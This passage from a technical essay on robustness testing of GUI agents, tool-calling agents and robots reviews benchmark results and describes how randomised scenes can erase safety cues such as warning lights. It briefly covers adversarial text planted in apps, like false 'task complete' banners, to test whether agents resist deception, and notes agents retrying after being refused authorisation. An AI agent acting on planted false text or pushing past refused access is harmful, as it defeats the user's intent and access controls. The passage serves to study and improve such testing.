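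The agents attempted every task in eight versions of the apps. One was the default, three changed the look (a black-and-white theme, a dark theme and an ornate script font) and four changed the text (German, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial descriptions). Each change applied to all six apps at once. In November 2025, the team reported more than 10,000 runs with seven agents. The table shows the average success rate of six models across all fifteen tasks.

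| Model | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark theme | German | Long text | Misleading text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 82 | 84 | 81 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 77 | 76 | 69 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 42 | 43 | 5 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 29 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
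| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's headline example is Kimi-VL, a small open model whose average success ranged from 63 per cent in one version to 4 per cent in another. Those figures leave out the tasks it failed in every version. Over all the tasks, as in the table, its success ranged from 29 to 2 per cent. The relative fall is about the same, but the second pair of figures shows that the model was weak in every version. Its lowest scores also came from the German and adversarial text. When only the look changed, its success stayed between 12 and 29 per cent.

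UI-TARS, a model built for operating interfaces, shows the clearest failure under a superficial change. Its score fell from 41 per cent in the default version to 5 per cent in the dark theme. UI-TARS uses only screenshots, and Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast may have caused the drop.

However, the team also tested UI-TARS at three screen resolutions. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, it succeeded in 6 per cent of runs with the dark theme and 69 per cent with the default look. The figures were 61 and 63 per cent at 1280 × 720, and 47 and 48 per cent at 480 × 320. The default-look figures are higher than in the table above, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The theme uses the same colours at every resolution, so low contrast alone probably does not explain the drop at 1920 × 1080. Testing the dark theme only at 1280 × 720 would have shown almost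 no effect.

### Stable averages and unstable tasks

The averages varied much less for GPT-4o (78 to 84 per cent) and Claude 4 Sonnet (69 to 82 per cent). Part of GPT-4o's stability probably comes from the accessibility tree. On a set of navigation, to-do and calendar tasks, GPT-4o with the tree succeeded every time in all six combinations of theme and language tested. With screenshots alone, it succeeded in 11 per cent of runs in five of the combinations and in none in the sixth. Its steady scores across themes are therefore weak evidence that it copes with visual changes.

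In another small experiment, the agents had to add items to the to-do list in ten versions based on popular fonts, colours and languages. GPT-4o with screenshots alone scored zero in all ten, so its performance was consistent only because it always failed. UI-TARS scored 100 per cent in nine versions but 33 per cent in the tenth, which changed only the font, to Roboto, one of the most popular on the web.

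Steady averages can also hide large swings on single tasks. The largest for GPT-4o was on forwarding a message, where its success ranged from 0 to 43 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet ranged from 20 to 100 per cent on the same task. (The paper's text gives Claude's highest figure as 75 per cent, but its full results include 100 per cent in the version with long descriptions.)

These swings are probably overestimates, because Ullrich and colleagues picked the task with the largest swing for each model. The samples also seem small. GPT-4o's success rates of 42.86 per cent with the script font and 7.14 per cent in the default version match 3 successes in 7 runs and 1 in 14. An ornate font seems unlikely to help an agent forward a message, so luck may account for much of the difference.

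Ullrich and colleagues also compare how much outcomes vary within one version and across all eight. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a single version. Repeated runs in only one version would therefore have made these three agents look much more predictable than they were.

### Misleading text is a different kind of change

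The misleading and adversarial versions add false statements to the apps, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Unlike a change of theme or font, such a banner is relevant to the task. If it were true, the agent should stop, so the agent has good reason to consider it and check whether it is true. These versions usefully test whether an agent can resist deception, but an average that combines them with themes and fonts doesn't properly measure either resistance to deception or robustness to superficial changes.

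The German version is a borderline case. The right action stays the same for an agent that can read German, but an agent that can't loses the information it needs. Long descriptions come closest to a superficial change, as long as the agent can still find the buttons it needs.

The ranking of conditions by difficulty changes for some agents when the two deceptive versions are excluded. The dark theme was by far the worst condition for UI-TARS, and German was the worst for Kimi-VL. On average, GPT-4o and Claude did at least as well with the deceptive text as in the default version.

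With misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL's average success rate rose from 8 to 23 per cent, and its success rate on the task of opening a named page rose from 6 to 100 per cent. The share of runs in which it opened an unrelated app also rose, from 3 to 36 per cent, though this measure excludes the page-opening task. The extra text may have led the model to click around more, which would raise both figures. A tester who looked only for drops in success would have missed this change in behaviour.

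### Loops and invalid actions

The team also counted loops, in which an agent repeats the same action or sequence of actions. In one run, GPT-4o clicked the same element over and over. Successful runs averaged 0.2 loops and failed runs 1.5. Loops may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, because an agent that is stuck for another reason has more time to repeat itself. UI-TARS looped most in the dark theme, where its performance also fell sharply, with about 2.2 loops per run compared with 1.2 in the default version.

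An invalid action is one that the software can't carry out, such as a click on an element that doesn't exist. GPT-4o made none in the default version and 0.07 per run with adversarial text, while Kimi-VL's rate rose from 0.01 to 0.21. UI-TARS made many more, from 0.71 per run in the dark theme to 2.60 with adversarial text. That is a 3.7-fold difference, although the paper's introduction gives a factor of five.

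Some of these errors come from the test set-up. The most common invalid actions for UI-TARS include "wait" and "finished", which are commands the model normally uses but the test software doesn't accept. Ullrich and colleagues wrote a layer to translate between the two sets of commands, so the counts partly measure how well that layer works. UI-TARS also failed almost every task in the dark theme, so its low count there isn't a sign of good behaviour.

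### Finding the right element

An OpenApps score doesn't show at which step the agent went wrong. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests one step on its own, grounding, in which a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the point to click. The click counts as correct if it lands inside the right element. The paper explicitly presents the test as domain randomisation, with archived web pages in place of a robot simulator.

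The test, from April 2026, uses 390 steps taken from recorded visits to websites. Software renders each page in four ways: unaltered, restyled (with a new visual theme and shuffled buttons), at 70 per cent zoom, and with smaller text. Each step has two instructions. The direct one names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the relational one describes it by its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Each model answered with and without first writing out its reasoning, which makes 16 conditions.

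Several of these changes move the target element on the screen, so the team scored whether each click hit the target, not the distance between the clicks in two versions. They also reviewed every step by hand and kept it only if all four versions passed. In each version, the marked target had to be correct and centred, the text realistic, the page not wildly implausible, and the instruction unambiguous.

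The three models each have about 7 billion parameters. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on interfaces, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with further reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of hits, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct, unaltered | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, unaltered | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
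| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

Zooming out lowered the hit rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons (three models, two kinds of instruction, with and without reasoning). Across all 12 comparisons, 485 hits became misses and 241 misses became hits.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where elements tend to be at one fixed scale, and they saw models click on whatever now occupied the target's old position. But 70 per cent zoom also shrinks every target to about half its area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. A tester could find out how much each effect contributes by counting how many misses land at the old position and how many fall just outside the target.

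### Instructions that describe a position

The type of instruction affected the hit rate far more than the look of the page did. On unaltered pages, replacing a direct instruction with a relational one lowered the hit rate by 27 percentage points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5. UI-TARS-1.5, which had the largest drop, scores 89.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding test.

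The right element is the same under both instructions, but the relational one also requires the model to find the neighbouring element and then work out the direction. In one example, a model told to click the link to the left of "Side effects" correctly wrote that this link was called "Interactions", then clicked a link on the right. The fall is therefore better explained by a missing skill than by sensitivity to wording. Testing people on the same screenshots would show how much of the fall comes from the instructions being harder to follow.

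Written reasoning helped UI-TARS-1.5, narrowing its gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49, but it made GTA1 worse in every condition. A robustness score for such a model therefore depends on whether the tester switched reasoning on, and test reports should include that setting.

### Many changed outcomes, almost the same average

When the pages were restyled, the changes in individual outcomes also largely cancelled out. Across the 12 comparisons, 698 of 4,680 paired outcomes (14.9 per cent) flipped. Of these, 378 went from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit, so the average hit rate fell by only 1.2 points. Zooming out flipped almost the same number of outcomes, 726, but mostly in one direction.

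Restyling had a significant effect in only one of the 12 comparisons. Pooling all 12 gives a z of about 2.2 on McNemar's test, just past the usual threshold, but this overstates the evidence for a drop because each of the 390 steps is counted 12 times.

The flip rate is hard to interpret for two reasons. Wang and colleagues don't report a noise floor, so some flips may be ordinary randomness. The software also chooses the neighbouring element for a relational instruction after altering the page, so if shuffling the buttons puts a different element next to the target, the instruction changes too. Under restyling, about 20 per cent of outcomes flipped with relational instructions and about 10 per cent with direct ones. The direct figure is the cleaner estimate of restyling's effect.

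### Noisy requests, decoy tools and failed calls

Testers of tool-using agents vary the text and the behaviour of the tools, since there is no picture to vary. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 199 tasks from five existing tests of tool use. In each task, the agent has to answer a single request with the right tool call. The paper applies 22 kinds of change to these tasks, each based on a reported bug in real agent software or on a published study, which produces 3,522 altered cases. Its results, reported in May 2026, cover OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

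| What changes | Example | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typing errors in the request, or a reworded tool description | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | A decoy with the same name as the right tool but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Names and stated cost or speed of tools | A decoy with a name ending in "_Fast" | About 40 points |
| Reply to the first call | A time-out, or a refusal because of too many requests | About 30 points |

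Changing the wording is a straightforward invariance test, and all the models did well on it. The decoys with speed or cost in their names are closer to a test for a shortcut. The most common error was to pick a tool because its name suggested efficiency, even though its description gave a higher cost. An agent is supposed to use both names and descriptions to choose a tool, so the correct answer depends on which should take priority.

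A failed call is a sensitivity test because the agent has to do something new. The software blocks the agent's first call, returns an error message, and scores the agent's next action. A second call to the right tool with the right parameters earns full credit.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Misleading names and stated costs lowered LoopTool-32B's accuracy by 51 points, from 78 to 27 per cent, and that of its 8-billion-parameter version by 43 points, from 71 to 28 per cent. The larger model's bigger drop mostly reflects its higher accuracy on the unaltered tasks, since the two were almost level on the altered ones. The closed model, o4-mini, showed much the same pattern as the open ones, losing 5 points to noisy wording, 16 to decoys, 33 to misleading names and costs, and 28 to failed calls.

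### Larger models and longer tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested more capable models on longer tasks. Their study first appeared in February 2026, and a later conference version covers 15 models up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them.

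The team measured three kinds of robustness with the same formula,

R = min(accuracy under the change / accuracy without it, 1)

The environment robustness test changed the tools' naming conventions and the format of data and replies. The prompt robustness test used GPT-4o to paraphrase each task's instructions in five ways. In the fault robustness test, tool calls had a 20 per cent chance of failing.

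R is the share of baseline success that the agent keeps, capped at 1. Like other measures based on averages, it misses changes that cancel out. The cap also removes chance increases but not chance decreases, so an agent that the change doesn't affect will score slightly below 1 on average.

Most of the models scored close to 1 on environment and fault robustness. Prompt robustness varied widely between models, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is reworded. They also caution that they tested only some of the environment changes that agents meet in use, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect an easy test.

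This is almost the reverse of the pattern in *AgentRobustBench*, where rewording did little harm and tool errors did a lot. Differences between the tests could explain this. Zhou and colleagues make the first tool call fail every time and score only the next response, whereas Rabanser and colleagues let the agent continue to the end of the task, with time to retry. A longer task also gives an early misreading of the instructions more chances to affect the result. The models differ too, so neither pattern can be assumed to hold for agents in general.

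OpenApps and GUI-Perturbed tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and small open models, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-5.5 or newer models. Recent papers may also test only small models. *AndroidReality* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, appeared in August but uses eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It pairs each task with one fixed alteration and uses the same pairs for every model. This makes the comparison between models fair, but makes it impossible to separate the effect of a type of change from the difficulty of the tasks that received it.

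### What randomised training gained

Domain randomisation began as a training method, and both *GUI-Perturbed* and *AgentRobustBench* include an attempt to train models on altered cases. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5 further on restyled, zoomed and small-text pages, using 6,500 examples in some runs and about 25,000 in others. None of the mixtures improved its average performance. Across all six fine-tuned versions, including one trained on ordinary examples, zoomed pages still caused a significant drop in 23 of 24 tests.

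Further training lowered the model's hit rate. On unaltered pages, the average was 63.3 per cent beforehand, 62.9 per cent after one pass over the larger set and 61.4 per cent after three passes. On zoomed pages with direct instructions, the hit rate fell from 85.3 to 77.2 per cent.

The experiment tested a narrow method on only one model. The team used a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original network unchanged, and its trainable part amounted to 0.042 per cent of the parameters. Training the same way on 25,000 ordinary examples from five public datasets didn't help either, which suggests that the method was at fault rather than the randomised pages. Wang and colleagues say only that this default recipe doesn't work. Fei and colleagues, as described earlier, did get large gains from further training a robot model on varied scenes.

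Zhou and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. They took a published recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools and changed only the data, replacing the 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The altered examples covered the first three groups of changes. Failed calls appeared only in the test.

| | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
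| Accuracy on unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Drop from noisy wording | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Drop from decoy tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Drop from misleading names and costs | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Drop from failed calls (held out) | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

Accuracy on altered tasks rose by about 6 points without falling on unaltered ones. Training on an even mix of clean and altered examples did almost as well, at 46.1 per cent. The model became no better at rejecting decoy tools, although it had trained on them. The drop in accuracy from failed calls shrank by about 27 per cent, although the training examples included none. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test cases but not for random variation between training runs, which the experiments with coloured mazes showed can matter.

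In another run, training only on noisy wording and decoys raised accuracy on a factor left out of training, the misleading names and costs, from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. Including misleading names and costs in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 per cent, so most of the benefit came from training on the factor itself.

The improvement on failed calls came from greater persistence. In the 1,194 cases where a call failed, the model trained on clean examples gave up in about 380, often telling the user that the tool had failed and to try later, and made a wrong call in 428. The model trained on altered examples gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 462. It succeeded in 106 more cases but also made 34 more wrong calls.

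Whether this is an improvement depends on the error. Retrying makes sense after a time-out, but the test also gives full credit for retrying after the agent is told it lacks authorisation, when stopping and telling the user may be the right response. A safety tester should score refused access separately from technical faults, because a refusal ought to change what the agent does.

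## Safety-relevant features that randomisation can remove

A safety-relevant feature is something the agent can observe that bears on harm and should change its behaviour. Common examples are warning lights, chemical labels, confirmation dialogues and web addresses. Randomisation software treats most of them as ordinary pixels or text, so it can erase them or make them useless without any error message. The agent may then pass a robustness test because the test no longer contains the information that should have stopped it.

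### New textures that cover a warning

Random textures like those Tobin and colleagues used would cover the corrosive-liquid symbol on a drum or turn a red stop light green. The drum still holds acid, so the right action hasn't changed. But a robot that handles it like any other drum would count as robust, because it behaved the same before and after the change.

Lighting can also hide a mark by leaving it in shadow. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for simulated robots, has a separate category for changes of light or texture that obscure a hazard.

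The risk is harder to control when a generative model draws the variants. In *ReShoot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a video model to change the appearance of robot-arm recordings. The model receives the outlines of the recorded scene and a caption with one edited detail, such as the colour of a bowl, and has to invent every other colour and texture. The redrawn frames differed from the originals at least as much in areas without the edited object as in areas with it. With this method, a request for a red bowl could also change the colour of a warning light or reduce a printed label to an illegible outline.

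### Cues that no longer predict the danger

A cue can stay fully visible and still stop being informative. Suppose a red lamp above a machine lights up in 95 per cent of the cases in which the machine is about to move, and in 1 per cent of other cases. If the machine is about to move 10 per cent of the time, the chance of movement when the lamp is lit is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009), or about 91 per cent.

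Now suppose the simulator switches the lamp on or off at random, whatever the machine is doing. The machine then has a 10 per cent chance of moving whether the lamp is lit or not. In training, an agent that stops for the lamp wastes time in nine stops out of ten, so the reward pushes it towards ignoring the lamp. In an invariance test, the tester would mark a careful agent as fragile because it stops when the lamp comes on.

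In the earlier notation, the tester has treated the lamp as a factor f although it carries information about the hidden state s. This mistake is easy to make when the tester draws every factor separately, because the lamp's setting then doesn't depend on the machine's state.

### Notices that a changed screen hides

Changing the layout of a computer screen can hide a warning without altering its text. Larger text can push the line "This will delete 240 files" out of view in a dialogue box. Zooming out can make a web address too small to read, and a pop-up added as clutter can cover a permission request. An agent that also reads the page's accessibility tree may still find the warning there.

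Web and sender addresses are often the best evidence that a message is fraudulent. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a risk benchmark for computer-using agents, describes agents that sometimes deleted or flagged phishing emails but tried to click links or open attachments in subtler ones. A variant that cuts off the sender's address could turn an obvious fraud into a subtle one, and a click on the link would then be weak evidence of how the agent handles the original email.

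A second model can help to find such variants. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a "watcher" that compares screenshots to check whether a new dialogue, permission request or system prompt covers part of the interface. It also checks whether the element the agent is about to use looks greyed out. A tester could run the same checks on each altered screen. They depend on appearance, though, and a grey theme might make every button look disabled, so a person should review a sample of the results.

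### Training that teaches the agent to ignore a cue

Covered marks, meaningless lamps and hidden notices are faults in the altered scenes, and they disappear when the default scene returns. Training on such scenes can make the loss of these cues permanent, because the agent may learn to ignore them everywhere, even where they are visible and correct.

Dupuis and colleagues' method shows how randomisation could remove a safety-relevant feature. It trains an agent on paired clean and distracting views, and penalises differences between the errors in the agent's value estimates across the views. This pushes the network to ignore whatever the distractions change and rely on the rest of the picture. If someone added a warning light to the distractions, the training would push the network to ignore the light too.

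Randomised training can also reduce the number of cues an agent uses. Dai and colleagues found that their randomised agents relied on a smaller set of more reliable visual cues when they had no information about the robot arm's joints. Designers often want this, but training does little to keep a safety cue in that set if the cue rarely affects the reward.

### Hazards the simulator never contained

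All these problems involve a safety cue that was in the original scene, but a simulator can also lack the hazard altogether. For example, Lyu and colleagues test tabletop tasks and leave interaction between robots and people to later work, so a good score on their benchmark can't show that a robot would stop for a person.

When the hazard itself is missing, the remedy is to build it, because protecting existing warning signs would not add one. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether robots carry out dangerous requests, drew on a pool of more than 2,000 objects and added 75 new household ones, including power strips, stoves and cleaning agents.

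Each problem needs its own check:

| Problem | How the tester can detect it |
|---|---|
| New texture or light covers a mark | Show a person the altered picture and ask what in it is dangerous |
| Cue no longer predicts the danger | Count in the log how often the danger occurs with and without the cue |
| Changed screen hides a notice | Check that the whole notice is visible and legible in the screenshot |
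| Agent has learned to ignore the cue | Switch the cue on and off in the default scene |
| Simulator lacks the hazard | Compare its contents with incident reports from the place of use |

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers described the underlying fault, excessive invariance, years before these agent tests. A model has this fault when its output stays the same after a change that should alter it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated it with a network that could be run backwards. For each photograph, only 1,000 of the network's internal values determined its answer. The researchers combined those 1,000 values from one photograph with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

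To a person, the new image showed the content of the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first photograph. A standard network that can't run backwards had the same weakness, though its outputs matched only approximately. Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right label but not for using all the relevant evidence. Similarly, if a robot can complete every training task without looking at the warning light, training doesn't reward it for looking.

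In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then showed that defences against one kind of error can make the other worse. Those defences trained classifiers to keep their answer despite small changes to an image's pixels. The team searched MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for small changes that would make a person read one digit as another. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

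Forty people labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. An automatic method changed a limited number of pixels in each of 100 images, and for 55 of them at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new digit. On the images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary classifier agreed with the human label 80 per cent of the time. Five defended classifiers agreed only 27 to 58 per cent of the time, often because they still gave the original digit.

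One defended classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of the test digits, it would still give the original label if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When researchers automatically altered 100 digits within this limit, the classifier gave the original label for 96 per cent of them, but its label matched people's for only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, its label matched people's for 12 per cent. The proof was correct, but the limit allowed changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

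The trade-off arises because the size of a pixel change does not show whether the digit has changed. Let d be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into another digit. Some harmless changes, such as shifting the whole digit sideways, alter the pixels by more than d. A classifier that only has to withstand changes smaller than d may fail on these, but one that has to withstand larger changes must give the same answer to two images that people read as different digits.

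Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone testing an agent therefore can't establish that a factor is superficial by setting a numerical range for it. For instance, a rule that allows any colour shift of up to 20 per cent could allow one that turns an amber light red.

The excessive invariance also extended beyond the range used in training. Classifiers trained to withstand brightness changes of 0.2 did worse than ordinary ones on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training, which do not change a digit's identity, made classifiers agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended classifier did. Randomising features known to be irrelevant may therefore reduce the problem.

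*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a cruder example. Turning every pixel black or white before classification removes most small disturbances, but it can also remove a faint stroke, so an image people read as a 4 can become identical to one they read as a 1. The robot models that seemed robust to rewording because they ignored instructions had the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues argue for considering accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together, since any one can look good while another is poor.

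### Varied colours in robot training

These classifier results raise the question of whether training a robot on many colours makes it worse at tasks in which colour matters. ReShoot gives a partial answer. Kim and colleagues took 43 recordings of a robot arm picking up a red cube and placing it on a tray, redrew each with a blue cube, and changed the instruction to match. They also took 100 recordings of a second arm doing four tasks with black objects, and redrew each in seven other colours. For each arm, they trained one policy on the original recordings alone and another on the originals plus the redrawn versions.

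| Test on a physical robot | Recordings only | With redrawn versions |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, as recorded | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Blue cube requested, red cube also present | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Black objects, as recorded | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| The same tasks in new colours | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The varied colours clearly helped with colours missing from the recordings. They may have hurt performance on the original red-cube task, where success fell from 70 to 50 per cent, but 20 trials are too few to tell. The two policies started from matched positions, and the reported p-value of 0.34 is consistent with seven positions where only the policy without varied colours succeeded and three where only the policy with them did. By the formula for paired runs given earlier, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 50 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

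Unlike the red-cube task, the two-cube test required the robot to use colour. The policy trained on varied colours did better on this test, delivering the blue cube in 9 of 21 trials. The 95 per cent interval for that success rate is about 22 to 66 per cent. It is unclear whether the robot disregarded the colour or fumbled the cube in the 12 failed trials.

These results don't show that varied colours teach a robot to ignore colour, probably because Kim and colleagues changed the colour word along with the cube, so "blue" always matched a blue object. Recolouring the cube without changing the instruction would have broken that link. However, their software rewrote the instruction from the edited caption without checking the video, so any mismatch between the instruction and the video would have entered the training data.

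Training on a mixture of recorded and redrawn scenes also involved a trade-off in simulation. On a sample of LIBERO-Plus, it raised overall success from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent, with the largest gain, 22.5 points, under camera changes, but performance on reworded instructions fell. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to the rewritten instructions, which moved the training language away from the test's wording.

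### Hazard recognition in current robots

Lyu and colleagues (June 2026) come closest to testing safety under visual change. Their simulator tracks contact force, distance from hot objects, clearance from edges, the gap between two arms and the order of steps. It adds to a robot's safety penalty whenever the robot enters a warning margin, even if it never crosses the hard limit. An arm that passes close to a hot pan therefore scores worse than one that goes around it, even if both finish the task.

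The team changed the rendered images but not the physical scene. They added changes in levels, starting with lighting, then appearance, then viewpoint and visibility, and finally patches designed to mislead the model. Across five models and ten scenarios, the safety cost rose before the rate of safe success fully collapsed, so a tester who counted only completed tasks would have noticed the danger late. The damage was clearest at the last two levels.

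This is indirect evidence about lost warnings. A robot that misjudges distances will come too close to a hot pan even if it knows the pan is hot. The last two levels also deliberately block the view or mislead the model, so they aren't superficial changes. Heat was the hardest kind of hazard for both models with detailed results, and Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the spatial precision that heat hazards demand. A tester would also want to know whether the picture showed that the object was hot.

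Chen and colleagues (April 2026) tested robots' sensitivity to danger using pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the robot is asked to place a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The movements are much the same, but the robot should refuse to place it on the stove. After training on safe tasks only, the π0 model, controlling a physical arm, completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. It handed an object to a soft mannequin standing in for a baby in 89 per cent of the safe trials and 82 per cent of the dangerous ones.

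Even the small gap between those averages isn't good evidence of caution. In simulation, π0 often reached the point just before harm and then failed for mechanical reasons. When the task was to insert something into a power socket, it reached that point in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent on the matching safe task. Measuring this stage separately prevents a dropped object from counting as a refusal.

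Adding refusal examples to the training data reduced dangerous completions on the physical arm from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while safe completions stayed about the same at 47.4 per cent. But the two tasks in each pair differ in their objects and in the wording of their instructions, so a robot could learn to refuse certain words without recognising danger in the scene. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs that looked or sounded alike. A stricter test would keep the instruction fixed and change only something visible, such as whether the stove is on.

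Little evidence addresses this exact problem. Lyu and colleagues varied the look of the scene but did not test hazard recognition separately. Chen and colleagues did isolate the difference between safe and dangerous requests, though not how well it held up under randomised visuals. For screen agents, the phishing examples in RiOSWorld suggest that subtle warnings are easier to miss, but RiOSWorld doesn't test what happens when the same warning appears in a new style. The four ways of losing information follow from how randomisation works, but how often each one affects real tests is still unknown.

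### Protecting and testing the features

A tester can guard against these losses in five steps.

1. **List the features.** Warehouse staff, maintenance engineers or a company's security team will know cues that the developers overlook. For each cue, the list should give the danger, the right action and the time by which the agent must act. Chen and colleagues based their hazard categories partly on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. The right action need not be to stop: *EmbodiSafety* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of response, covering choices such as continuing, adapting or asking a person for help, and scores the reason as well as the choice.
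2. **Protect each feature or vary it with its hazard.** Protecting it means leaving it out of the random draws. Varying it is better when real versions differ, as long as the software draws the danger first and the cue afterwards.
3. **Check that the agent can observe it.** A still picture isn't enough for a flashing light, which might be dark in every frame that the agent receives. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models detect unsafe actions in households, low frame rates missed brief hazards and five frames a second worked best.
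4. **Pair the tests.** For each superficial change, the tester runs the scene with the warning off and with it on, under both the default and the altered look.
5. **Report both results.** Invariance and sensitivity each get their own figure, with the number of cases behind it.

For a warning light at a crossing, the linked draw might look like this:

```
danger = draw whether a forklift is approaching
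light  = draw on or off, using the real odds given danger
design = draw one of the light designs in use at the site
look   = draw floor, shelves and room lighting
reject the scene if a reviewer can't tell whether the light is on
```

The "real odds" can include occasional broken lights and false alarms, as long as they occur about as often as at the site. For the sensitivity test, the tester can make danger more common than it really is, which doesn't change how likely the light is to come on when there is danger.

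A similar comparison is possible inside the network. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) renders the same simulator state with different textures and lighting, measures how much the network's internal representation changes, and divides this by the average distance between representations of different scenes. Without the division, a network that represented every scene in nearly the same way would look extremely robust. For a safety test, a better divisor would be the distance between representations of the same scene with the warning light on and off.

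### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries boxes across a warehouse. An amber light at each crossing comes on when a forklift approaches, and the robot should then stop before the line. The tester first does 400 pairs of runs with the light off, changing the floor, shelves and room lighting in one run of each pair. The robot drives on in all 400 default runs and in 388 of the altered ones, so its invariance is 97 per cent.

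The tester then runs 200 cases with the light on, half with the default look and half with an altered one. The robot stops in 120 of them, or 60 per cent. If the cases are independent, the 95 per cent interval is about 53 to 67 per cent, so bad luck can't explain the result.

A single score would hide this. If the light is on at 2 per cent of real crossings, the robot's overall rate of right decisions is 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 60, or 96.3 per cent. If it always stopped for the light, the rate would be 97.1 per cent, less than one percentage point higher. Yet a robot that makes 500 crossings a day would find the light on ten times and drive through it four times.

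The average of 60 per cent could also have different causes, which the results for each look can separate. Here are two possible patterns:

| Pattern | Stops with default look | Stops with altered look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered look interferes | 96 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| The robot responds poorly everywhere | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

If the altered look interferes with the robot's response to the light, a reviewer should check whether the light is still visible in those scenes. If it isn't, the test caused the failures, and the tester must repair and rerun the variants. If the light is plainly visible, the robot isn't robust. When the robot responds poorly under every look, repairing the variants won't help, and the fault may come from its training. Invariance with the light on could then be 100 per cent, if the robot missed the light at the same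 crossings under both looks.

### Removing a cue on purpose

Bulbs fail and labels fall off, so a safe robot arguably shouldn't depend on one amber light, and a test that keeps every warning in place could be too easy. This is a good reason to remove cues deliberately, in a separate test with its own score. Runs in which randomisation removed a cue by accident still shouldn't count as evidence of invariance.

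Removing a cue is a fair test if another cue remains and the tester has defined the right action. For example, if the warning light at a crossing is broken but a robot can see a forklift coming, the robot should stop, and driving on is a failure. If the forklift is hidden behind a wall and the light looks the same as it does at a safe crossing, the robot can't tell the two situations apart. If it stops with probability a in both, it is right with probability a when a forklift is coming and 1 − a when none is, so over equal numbers of the two cases it averages 50 per cent, whether it is careful or reckless.

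The tester can fix this by defining a safe response to missing information. For example, a site might require robots to slow down at any crossing where they can't see a working light. The missing light is then a cue, provided that the robot can tell a broken light from one that is off, perhaps because working lights show a small green lamp. The tester can compare crossings with and without the green lamp and check that the robot slows down only when the lamp is missing. An oddly missing cue may also reveal the test, which the next section discusses.

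## Testing safety behaviour when the agent may recognise a test

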